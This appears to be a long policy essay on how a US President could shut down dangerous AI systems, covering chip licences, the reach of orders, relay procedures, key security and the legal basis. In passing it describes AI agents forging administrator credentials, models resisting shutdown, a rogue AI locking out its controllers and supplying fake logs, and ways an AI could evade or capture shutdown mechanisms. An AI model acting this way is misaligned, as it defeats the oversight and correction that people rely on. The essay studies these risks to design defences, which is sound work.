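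Designs differ on what happens at expiry. Petrie's chip stops completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows either a shutdown or reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND version in which the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A slow chip might let its owner save work and find out what had gone wrong. But 100,000 chips at 1 per cent can still do about as much as 1,000 at full speed, enough to run many copies of a model, so a complete halt seems better for an emergency.

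### What exists and what needs hardening

Much of the technology is already in use. CNAS points out that iPhones block unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. RAND compared its own scheme to Intel On Demand, which Intel sells to unlock features of a chip. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100, a widely used AI chip, can reject altered firmware and prevent an owner from going back to an older version.

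These features are weaker against a well-funded attacker who can work on the chip in a laboratory. CNAS wants manufacturers to start with chips that show evidence of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit, and work towards chips that resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also favours periodic authorisation, but concedes that such measures would be imperfect and would only reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

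An emergency switch would need different security measures from an anti-smuggling scheme. If a President tried to stop a rogue AI system in an American data centre, the building's owner would probably cooperate, and the AI system could not take a chip to a laboratory to tamper with it. The system would be more likely to attack the computers that issue the licences. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key for one of the company's internal software servers and used it to forge administrator credentials. An AI system that did the same to a licensing authority could issue itself unlimited licences, even if the chips were tamper-proof.

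Later proposals refine the basic idea. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests that a chip might require a licence only for computations above a certain size, so that small jobs could continue during an emergency. Petrie's earlier design relied on firmware, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) builds the switch into the chip's circuits. It scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but essential operation. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the chip's area.

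Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which returns a licence valid only for that number. The block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip gains nothing. Petrie chose this over an "off" signal because a signal cannot reliably reach a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

The arrangement also means that the chips would never run again if somebody destroyed every copy of the authority's keys. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and, to guard against theft, requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing. But if every party must sign, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing. His 2024 paper mentions requiring only a fraction of the regulators to sign, such as two-thirds, which would weaken that veto.

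### How quickly the chips would stop

Suppose that licences last 24 hours, that each chip gets a new one when the old one expires, and that renewals are spread evenly through the day. If the authority stops issuing licences at noon, the share of chips still running after *t* hours is 1 − *t*/24. A quarter of the chips have stopped by six in the evening, half by midnight, and all by noon the next day. The average chip stops 12 hours after the cutoff.

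In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 4,200 would still be running after 23 hours. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, and the software can regroup the remaining chips, they could run about 520 copies. Training is more fragile. If 1,000 chips with randomly scattered expiry times were training a model together, the first would stop after about a minute and a half on average, and the run would fail unless its software could replace that chip.

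Shorter licences would let the authorities stop chips faster. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Withholding it would stop the average chip in 30 seconds and all of them within a minute, but a one-minute fault at the licensing authority would have the same effect. With 24-hour licences, an hour's fault would stop only about 4 per cent of the chips.

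Engineers could avoid even that loss by renewing each licence when it still had 12 hours to run. The chips could then keep running through any fault shorter than 12 hours. In an emergency, though, none of them would stop for the first 12 hours, and the average time to stop would rise to 18 hours. No choice of licence length removes this trade-off, because any spare time that protects the chips from an accidental fault also lets a dangerous model run for longer.

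Petrie's later paper suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. That is reasonable for disabling stolen chips but very slow for stopping an attack in progress. The paper also assumes about two renewals a day for each block. With a million chips and 1,000 blocks on each, the authority would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each block needed a new licence every minute, the authority would have to issue nearly 17 million a second.

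Owners could delay a shutdown further by saving up licences. Petrie's firmware design would ideally let a chip store several to avoid needless interruptions. A chip with seven daily licences could run for another week after the authority stopped issuing them. Regulators could require proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more, but that adds another check that could fail when there is no crisis.

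For a known data centre with a cooperative owner, phoning the operator would be much faster than withholding licences. Withholding licences would be more useful if the operator refused or had lost control of the building's computers, but the President would need the licences to be in place beforehand.

Hardware off-switches are not yet in place. Ansari says that companies can already suspend cloud customers' accounts, but classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If the work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could reach existing chips within a year. It would be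 less secure, but it is the only version that a President taking office in 2029 could realistically expect to be in use.

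## What a presidential order could not reach

A shutdown order stops only the machines that people obeying the President can switch off. The order's reach, meaning the share of the threatening activity it would stop, is close to 100 per cent if a model runs only in its developer's American data centres, and falls with each copy running elsewhere.

### Copies the order would miss

Open-weight models are the most obvious gap, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The President could make the developer close its download page, but people who already have the file could keep using and sharing it, and the developer has no full list of who they are.

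How much that matters depends on how good those models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That figure is more than a year old, and test scores can overstate how well a model works in real use. But if the gap is still close to three months, an order against a closed model with an alarming new ability would not help for long, because people could soon download a model that was nearly as good.

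Theft would remove even that delay. A model with a trillion numerical weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An order to the developer would stop the developer's copies but not the thief's. An AI agent with access to the weights could in principle copy them itself. Good security can prevent both kinds of copying.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of known large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. These shares are only a rough guide, because the survey covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total and companies have built a great deal since. A President's power over data centres abroad depends partly on who owns them. An American company can usually shut down its servers in Ireland from its headquarters, so a President who can command the company can probably have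 them shut down, unless the Irish government objects. He has much less power over a foreign company's data centre, even one full of American chips.

In November 2026 the US government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule covers shipments, so it gives the President no way to switch off chips that have already arrived. Operating licences could provide one, but only if manufacturers had built them into the chips.

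Finally, modest open-weight models run on a good laptop or gaming computer. Nobody keeps a register of these private machines, so the President would not know whom to send the order to.

An order can miss all these copies and still disrupt a lot of harmless activity abroad. TechRadar points out that a European company might keep its application in a Frankfurt data centre but rely on a model hosted in another country. If that country is the United States, an order from Washington could break the application. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a survey in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services. The survey came from Proton, which benefits from such worries because it sells European alternatives to American online services. Still, the June order against Anthropic's models showed that the worries are reasonable.

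If worried customers move to suppliers outside the United States, the next order will reach fewer of the AI systems they use. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that kill-switch legislation could make foreign AI more attractive.

### An agent that changes models

Even if the order stopped every copy of a dangerous model, the agent using it might keep running on another model. In an interview with USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a colleague of Bambauer's, compared an AI system to a stage play in which the language model is the actor and the harness supplies the stage and the script. If the actor leaves, an understudy can take over. A harness that lost its connection to OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to a model hosted by Amazon, Google or xAI, and then to a Chinese model if no American model was available.

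The new model could pick up roughly where the old one stopped, because the harness would still have the task and the agent's notes. Nguyen says a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can be spread across several computers. He concludes that a kill switch has to stop the harness, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee this.

Nguyen's argument works well when the harm comes from the agent's instructions, as when a criminal tells an agent to attack banks, but it is weaker when the harm comes from the model. A replacement model might refuse to continue an attack that a frontier model started, or might not be skilled enough. The harness would also need an account with each new supplier, and the suppliers could block it once somebody told them what to look for. That is a good reason to send an order to several companies at once, and it makes an order to only one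 look much less useful.

A harness and an open-weight model on the same computer can keep running without an internet connection, so the claim about the internet is also too strong. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so an order might fail even on machines it reached.

### Drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), the RAND scientist who doubted that anyone could stop AI on a global scale, considers an AI system that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take quickly and alone: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

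He describes several ways to attack the internet. One relies on the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about the addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and the US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same time.

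The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to stop because nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI system could also skip the names and use the numerical addresses directly.

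The last method is to disconnect the physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. All three methods would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet.

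The nuclear option would use the electromagnetic pulse from warheads exploding high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground. It is the only one of Vermeer's options that would require the President's existing nuclear briefcase. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse inside it tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would probably damage the power grid more than the chips. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

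Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though they remain speculative. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete the rogue system. But a program strong enough to do this might need the same independence that made its target dangerous, and people could then lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is extremely important. He also concludes that countries should coordinate before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, but he says that where officials can identify specific targets, something like cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

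### Why large data centres still matter

The most capable models depend on large data centres, which officials could list in advance. A cluster with tens of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a town, and it has an owner, an address and a power contract. Wasinger and Yang's plan concentrates on these sites because shutting them down might remove most of the danger, even if weaker systems kept running elsewhere.

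This reply to the problem of reach is strongest for training, since developers train frontier models on very large numbers of chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. If one copy needs eight chips, as in the earlier licence example, a thief could run it on a single server in an office. But 5,000 copies would need 40,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Shutting down the large sites would therefore limit the size of an attack but might not end it.

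Vermeer points out that a rogue AI system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices while getting past their defences, whereas the people opposing it could use whole data centres. They would lose that advantage if the President had switched the data centres off. An order that spared the clusters needed for defence would be more useful than one that stopped everything, provided those clusters were still secure.

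### What a partial shutdown gains

Suppose that 100 copies of a dangerous model are running, 70 of them on machines in the United States, and that the President's order stops all 70. If every copy does the same amount of harm, the order at first cuts the harm by 70 per cent, but the other 30 copies keep running and can spread to new machines.

After one doubling there are 60 copies, and after two there are 120. Getting back to 100 takes log₂(100/30), or about 1.7, doublings. More generally, if the order stops a fraction *r* of the copies and the rest double every *d* days, the total returns to its original level after *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *r*)) days. The table gives the delay for different values.

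| Copies stopped, out of 100 | Doublings to recover | Delay if copies double every hour | Delay if they double every day | Delay if they double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days |
| 70 | 1.7 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 days | 52 days |
| 90 | 3.3 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 days | 100 days |
| 99 | 6.6 | 6.6 hours | 6.6 days | 199 days |

Stopping more copies helps, but the doubling time matters more. Stopping 99 of 100 copies instead of 70 makes recovery take a little under four times as long, while slowing the doubling from once an hour to once a day makes it take 24 times as long. If the copies double every hour, they could return to full strength before the President's advisers agree on what to do next. If they double every month, engineers have more than seven weeks to find the survivors and repair the security holes that let them spread. If the copies cannot spread,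 the reduction is permanent.

The formula leaves out chip supply and differences in how much damage each copy does, either of which could change the answer. The surviving copies might run out of suitable chips, especially if American data centres stayed closed to them, and would then take longer to recover. But the 30 survivors might include the copies doing most of the damage, so that stopping 70 per cent of the copies would stop much less than 70 per cent of the harm.

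### Britain's answer

In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government order an emergency AI shutdown. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they use, in an emergency.

The UK government rejected the idea on 11 September. In a statement reported in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), it said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. It also said that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and that it would continue to study the risks through its AI Security Institute.

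These reasons apply to only part of the proposal. Blocking British users' access to a model is different from shutting down a data centre in Britain. If an attack were running partly from a British data centre, stopping that centre would be worthwhile even if machines in other countries continued. But the government is right that Britain alone could do little about a model that runs mainly abroad. Hale (2026) covered the rejection in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, whose headline quotes a similar worry about superintelligent systems "created in the US".

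But that argument is weaker in the United States. If the most dangerous systems are American, an American switch would reach many more of them than a British one would. It would still not reach copies that had been moved abroad.

In October the British government proposed a clause that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including broad discretion to inspect them, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A company with no staff, property or customers in Britain might ignore the government's demands, and a President who gave orders to foreign companies would have the same difficulty.

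Around the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year to agree what he calls a Manchester Compact. His proposal is closer to the advance coordination that Vermeer recommends, but countries would still need to settle who shuts down what, and at whose request.

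### A channel to China

The President would need the Chinese government's help to stop copies running in China. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, the name Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the countries also created a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which would meet by November.

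News coverage fairly compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, which lets two governments talk in a crisis without giving either control over the other's weapons. Neither announcement contained a promise to shut anything down. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a goal of the talks, meant to let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

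Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI the same day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new American chip restrictions among the tests that relations now face.

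In an emergency, American officials could use the channel to give China the network addresses of machines running a dangerous model and ask it to disconnect them. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the request was honest or a trick to disable their computers. They would want evidence of which system was responsible and where it was running. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants played the President's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They also identified attribution, or working out who or what was behind the attack, as a key need in shaping the international response.

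The channel could also help with an order that affected only American machines. If large American networks suddenly went offline, China might suspect that the United States was preparing for war. A quick explanation would be useful even without Chinese cooperation, but only if Chinese officials believed it.

### Would stopping alone help rivals?

A President considering a shutdown would probably hear that it would hand China the lead in AI. Chinese developers could continue training and selling their models while American companies were stopped, and some customers who switched to them might never return. The President might regret a shutdown that prevented one disaster but allowed a hostile government to develop the most powerful AI first.

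But an emergency shutdown need not last long. If American companies were three months ahead of their nearest rivals, a three-day shutdown would shorten their lead by about a thirtieth. A model that its developer cannot control is also a doubtful advantage, and China would want it stopped too if it was attacking Chinese computers as well as American ones. The objection is much stronger against a shutdown with no end date, or against repeated false alarms that made American services unreliable.

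But even a short shutdown could leave the country more exposed to attack. Bambauer told USA Today that AI can help find and fix the security holes that human programmers have left across the internet, and that a kill switch could remove this help. If the President stopped every American model, attackers using Chinese or open-weight models could continue while American defenders lost their best tools. He could avoid most of this risk by stopping only the system that caused the crisis, as long as his officials knew which one it was.

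## How an order would get from the President to the machines

Once officials know which system to stop, they still have to get a valid order to whoever can stop it. No public plan for an AI football explains how they would do this. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the group's proposed kill switch as mostly a set of procedures for stopping advanced systems quickly. The US government already has a similar procedure for mobile phone networks.

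### A shutdown procedure for mobile phones

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities feared similar attacks in New York and cut mobile service in four of the area's road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014), a collection of court papers, includes an official account of the disorder this caused just when people most needed their phones. A presidential advisory committee led by the telecoms industry then asked for a single process, so that the government would give consistent instructions and carriers would know an order was genuine. Officials approved that process, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), in March 2006.

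Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides that a network should be shut down. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a joint office of the government and the telecoms industry. The centre authenticates the request and asks a fixed series of questions to check whether a shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the carriers in the affected area, which could be one tunnel or a whole city. A similar process restores service.

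The procedure is meant mainly to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. It also requires officials to consider that people nearby would be unable to call 911.

An AI version could usefully copy SOP 303's separate office for checking each request and its plan for restoring normal service. But an AI football would start with the President and presumably be compulsory, while SOP 303 gives the President no role and the department calls the process voluntary.

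The procedure became controversial after August 2011, when San Francisco's BART transit agency cut mobile service in four stations for three hours during a protest over a police shooting. It is unclear whether BART followed SOP 303. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* says only that it "supposedly" did. In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for SOP 303, and the department replied that it couldn't find the document.

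EPIC sued the Department of Homeland Security in 2013. The department then found the 30-page procedure, *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303*, and withheld most of it, although it is unclassified. A district judge ruled for EPIC that November. In February 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed his decision, accepting that publication could endanger lives. EPIC got a less heavily censored copy that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

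The department argued that the procedure had to be secret because bombers who knew the verification methods could impersonate the officials involved and disable it, keeping the bombers' phones working. An AI system that can imitate voices might be able to impersonate officials more easily than a bomber could. But authentication can be secure even when the procedure is public. Someone who knows exactly how digital signatures work still can't forge one without the private key. The government could therefore publish most of an AI shutdown procedure, including the conditions for using it, and keep only the keys and the staff's contact details secret.

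### Following one order

Suppose officials have traced an attack on several hospitals to agents running on one company's newest model, and the President decides to stop it. The steps below are inferred from the nuclear procedure and SOP 303.

1. The President proves who he is, probably with a code card like the nuclear one. He might have lost the card, or he might be acting on a false briefing.
2. He picks a prepared option, such as suspending one model or stopping everything the company runs. The options could easily be out of date, because companies keep releasing new models and moving them between data centres. They also license models to other firms. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that a mid-sized firm has built on a licensed model and runs on rented machines. The developer has no control over that copy, so an order to the developer alone would miss it.
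3. His staff write the order and sign it with a private key. The order specifies the company, the model, the action, an expiry time and a serial number. Without the last two, an attacker could save a copy of an old order and send it again. A thief with the key could write new ones, and a network failure could stop the real one from arriving.
4. A duty officer at the company checks the signature, then rings the government on a number the company already has on file. The officer may be asleep, or may forward the order to the company's lawyers and wait. OpenAI has staff on call, but a small firm running a licensed model may have nobody on duty at three in the morning.
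5. Staff or software stop the model. An attacker may have disabled the tools they need. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. Somebody would then have to go to the building.
6. Somebody confirms that the machines have stopped. The company's own records may be false, as in Colgan and colleagues' example, where the agent gives the firm fake logs for weeks. A telecoms carrier could check independently by measuring the traffic leaving the building. The electricity meter would be less reliable, because it would also read zero if the building had switched to its generators.

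Several of these failures could happen at once. Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile AI system would try to cause this by deceiving or threatening the people who might order a shutdown and by breaking into the computers that would carry it out.

Even with no adversary, an order to many companies could fail at one or more of them. If each of ten companies has a 95 per cent chance of verifying and carrying out the order on time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If each company had a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 90 per cent.

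Sending the decision through the White House also adds steps. In ControlAI's example, an engineer notices that his company's AI is taking actions nobody intended. Under a presidential system, his warning would go through the company to Washington, and the order might come back to the same engineer. If he has the access and his employer agrees, he should stop the model first and tell the President afterwards.

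### Sending an order or holding a key

The government could order companies to shut down their machines, or it could hold a key that stops the machines directly. Accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on which of these it would allow. The German broadcaster DW says the Department of Homeland Security could order a private company to shut down a model. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes the department shutting systems off using mechanisms that companies would have to build, which could mean a direct key. DW's account matches the bill better, because the bill sets duties for companies under an emergency order.

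A direct key would be faster. It would remove the duty officer and most of the work in the fifth step, so connected machines could stop within seconds. It would also work if a company refused to obey.

But the duty officer is also a safeguard. A thief who stole the government's signing key under the first design would still have to fool an officer at each company, and any of those officers could expose the fraud by calling Washington. With a direct key, the thief could stop every connected data centre before anyone could check the order. A President could misuse the key just as quickly, perhaps against a company he disliked, and the company could not object until its machines were off.

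A direct key could work through a signed stop command, but an attacker could block the command by cutting the network link. It could instead work through the expiring chip licences described earlier, which would run out if the link were cut.

A rogue AI system would try to keep the machines running. A foreign government that wanted to damage the American economy might try to stop them, and if the machines needed renewable licences to run, it would only have to block renewals until the licences expired. Engineers would have to defend against both attacks, and a measure that makes one harder can make the other easier.

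For most emergencies, sending an order seems better. It adds a delay of minutes, but an honest company would cause that delay only once. The government could also combine the two designs by sending an order first and using the key only if the company failed to confirm the shutdown within, say, 15 minutes. Companies would have little reason to stall, and a duty officer who spotted a forged order would have time to raise the alarm. The key could still be stolen, so the government would have to protect it even if nobody ever used it.

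### The switch as a target

Nuclear weapons must always work on a valid order and never without one, which is difficult to achieve even on isolated networks. Until 2019, the system that would carry a President's strike order relied on floppy disks, which made it hard to hack over the internet. AI data centres, by contrast, have to be online to serve customers. A dedicated line for shutdown orders would help, but it would still end at a computer in the same building as the model, where a hostile AI system might already have control.

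The *Washington Examiner* piece, by self-described lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new risks for infrastructure the economy depends on, without solving the problem it is meant for. It favours rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing in advance to reduce the weak points an AI system could exploit, known as its "attack surface". A government switch in every data centre would add to those weak points.

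This is a strong objection to a direct key but a weaker one to sending companies orders. Companies already have controls that can stop their own models, and an attacker who broke into those controls could cause an outage today. Sending companies a signed request to use them adds only a modest risk.

One way to protect the switch is to require more than one person to approve its use. Whether this slows an order depends on how many people hold keys. Suppose each holder has an 80 per cent chance of answering in time, a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any particular key, and these events are all independent.

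| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders answer | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 80% | 1% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 94.2% | 0.001% |

Requiring keys from both of two people makes theft harder but also makes a real order more likely to fail. Requiring keys from any two of five people reduces both risks compared with a single key, if the holders fail independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a failed phone network could cut off all five at once, and the same false evidence could convince all of them. The President could still decide, with the other holders only confirming that the order came from him.

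Another protection is to keep the key on a device that never connects to a network, so that a hacker can't steal it remotely. This is the best technical argument for an actual briefcase, because an aide could carry the signing device and stay close to the President. An offline device would suit occasional orders but not chip licences, which an authority might have to sign thousands of times a second. That authority could keep a master key offline and use it to approve temporary keys for the connected machines, so that a key stolen from one of them would soon expire.

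The government could also limit what each key can do. A key that can suspend only one company's models, for at most a day, is less valuable to steal and less harmful to use by mistake. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a switch could cause economic harm if officials triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. With such narrow keys, however, stopping an attack that used five companies' models would take five orders.

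Drills would find some of the remaining faults. Officials have periodically updated SOP 303's list of names and phone numbers, and details like these tend to be wrong in a procedure nobody practises. A test message would show whether the duty officers answer, but a company would have to actually shut down a small cluster to learn whether its tools work. Staff would also have to check a message marked as a drill as carefully as a real one. Otherwise an attacker could get the machines stopped by labelling a forged order as a drill.

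### When the President can't be reached

The President might be unreachable because he is in surgery, as Reagan was in 1981, or on an aircraft with a broken communications link. In the nuclear system this is a very serious failure, because a strike needs his authority. It matters less for AI, because a company can generally stop its own model without asking the White House. The exception is models that companies have deployed to the military, which Trump's June memo bars them from disabling.

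A successor would need working credentials, so the Vice President could have an AI code card and a set of options, just as a second nuclear football already follows him. A planned handover would be simple. NTI describes the nuclear football changing hands almost unnoticed at the inauguration, and the old President's AI credentials could expire at noon that day, when the new President's took effect.

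A sudden illness would be harder to handle. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the Vice President becomes acting President if the President declares in writing that he can't do the job, or if the Vice President and a majority of the cabinet declare it for him. Somebody would then have to deactivate the President's card. If a company received conflicting orders from the President and Vice President before that happened, a single office that authenticated every order, as in SOP 303, could tell it which was valid.

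The President could also authorise somebody in advance to act for him, as Eisenhower did with certain nuclear commanders. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security might be allowed to suspend one model for 24 hours if the President had not answered within 15 minutes. This would be much safer than delegating a nuclear strike, because the company could restart the model. But if the secretary was easier to deceive, an attacker would have a reason to block the President's calls. The secretary should therefore have narrower options than the President and should have to authenticate in the same way.

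### Communications that rely on AI

Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command, the President's exercise of authority over the weapons, from the communications that support it. A shutdown order would have the same two parts, and AI could affect either. An AI tool that summarises intelligence for the President's advisers could influence his decision, and one that manages a phone company's network could affect whether the order gets through.

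If the hostile system had broken into either tool, officials might be relying on that system to help shut itself down. A successful order could also disrupt communications. If a phone company manages its network with the model that the President has just stopped, the confirmation might not get through, and neither might a later order to turn the model back on. Each prepared option would need a list of the communications that depend on the models it would stop.

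The White House would also need a way to send the order without AI. This could be as simple as a direct phone line to each duty officer, a satellite phone in case the line fails, and printed codes for the officers to check by hand. A drill with every AI tool switched off would show whether the system works. Money and attention for it might be hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) says that modernising even the nuclear command system has received less attention than modernising the systems that deliver the weapons.

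Phoning the companies would take longer than sending them all a message, but not unreasonably long. If each call took three minutes, one official could reach ten companies in half an hour, and five officials could reach them in six minutes. A large company could then take hours to stop all its models.

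## What the President could lawfully order today

A code card would prove that an order came from the President, but not that he had the legal power to give it. No federal statute gives him general power to stop AI systems. He would have to rely on laws about exports, communications, foreign transactions, defence production and the electric grid, none of which Congress wrote to shut down AI. The one real case is from June 2026, when his administration used export law to take two models offline.

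### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he told the company that it needed a licence before exporting either model or giving it to any "foreign person", "wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model, but that week it had released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, to the public.

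The order covered foreigners in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its older models running.

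*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

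Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

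A cabinet secretary's letter took both models offline within hours, without a dedicated device like the proposed "football." This is the closest the United States has come to a government switch for AI.

### Why export law may not fit

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for products and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public comment. In August 2022 it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

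If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, these rules treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

Using a model probably does not count as receiving it. When someone types a question into Fable, the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The government would likely reply that a rival can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. However, engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed-export rule still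 does not cover finished programs. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing controls did not cover it.

The provisions Lutnick cited don't settle the matter either. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality and named no military use. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits his order more closely.

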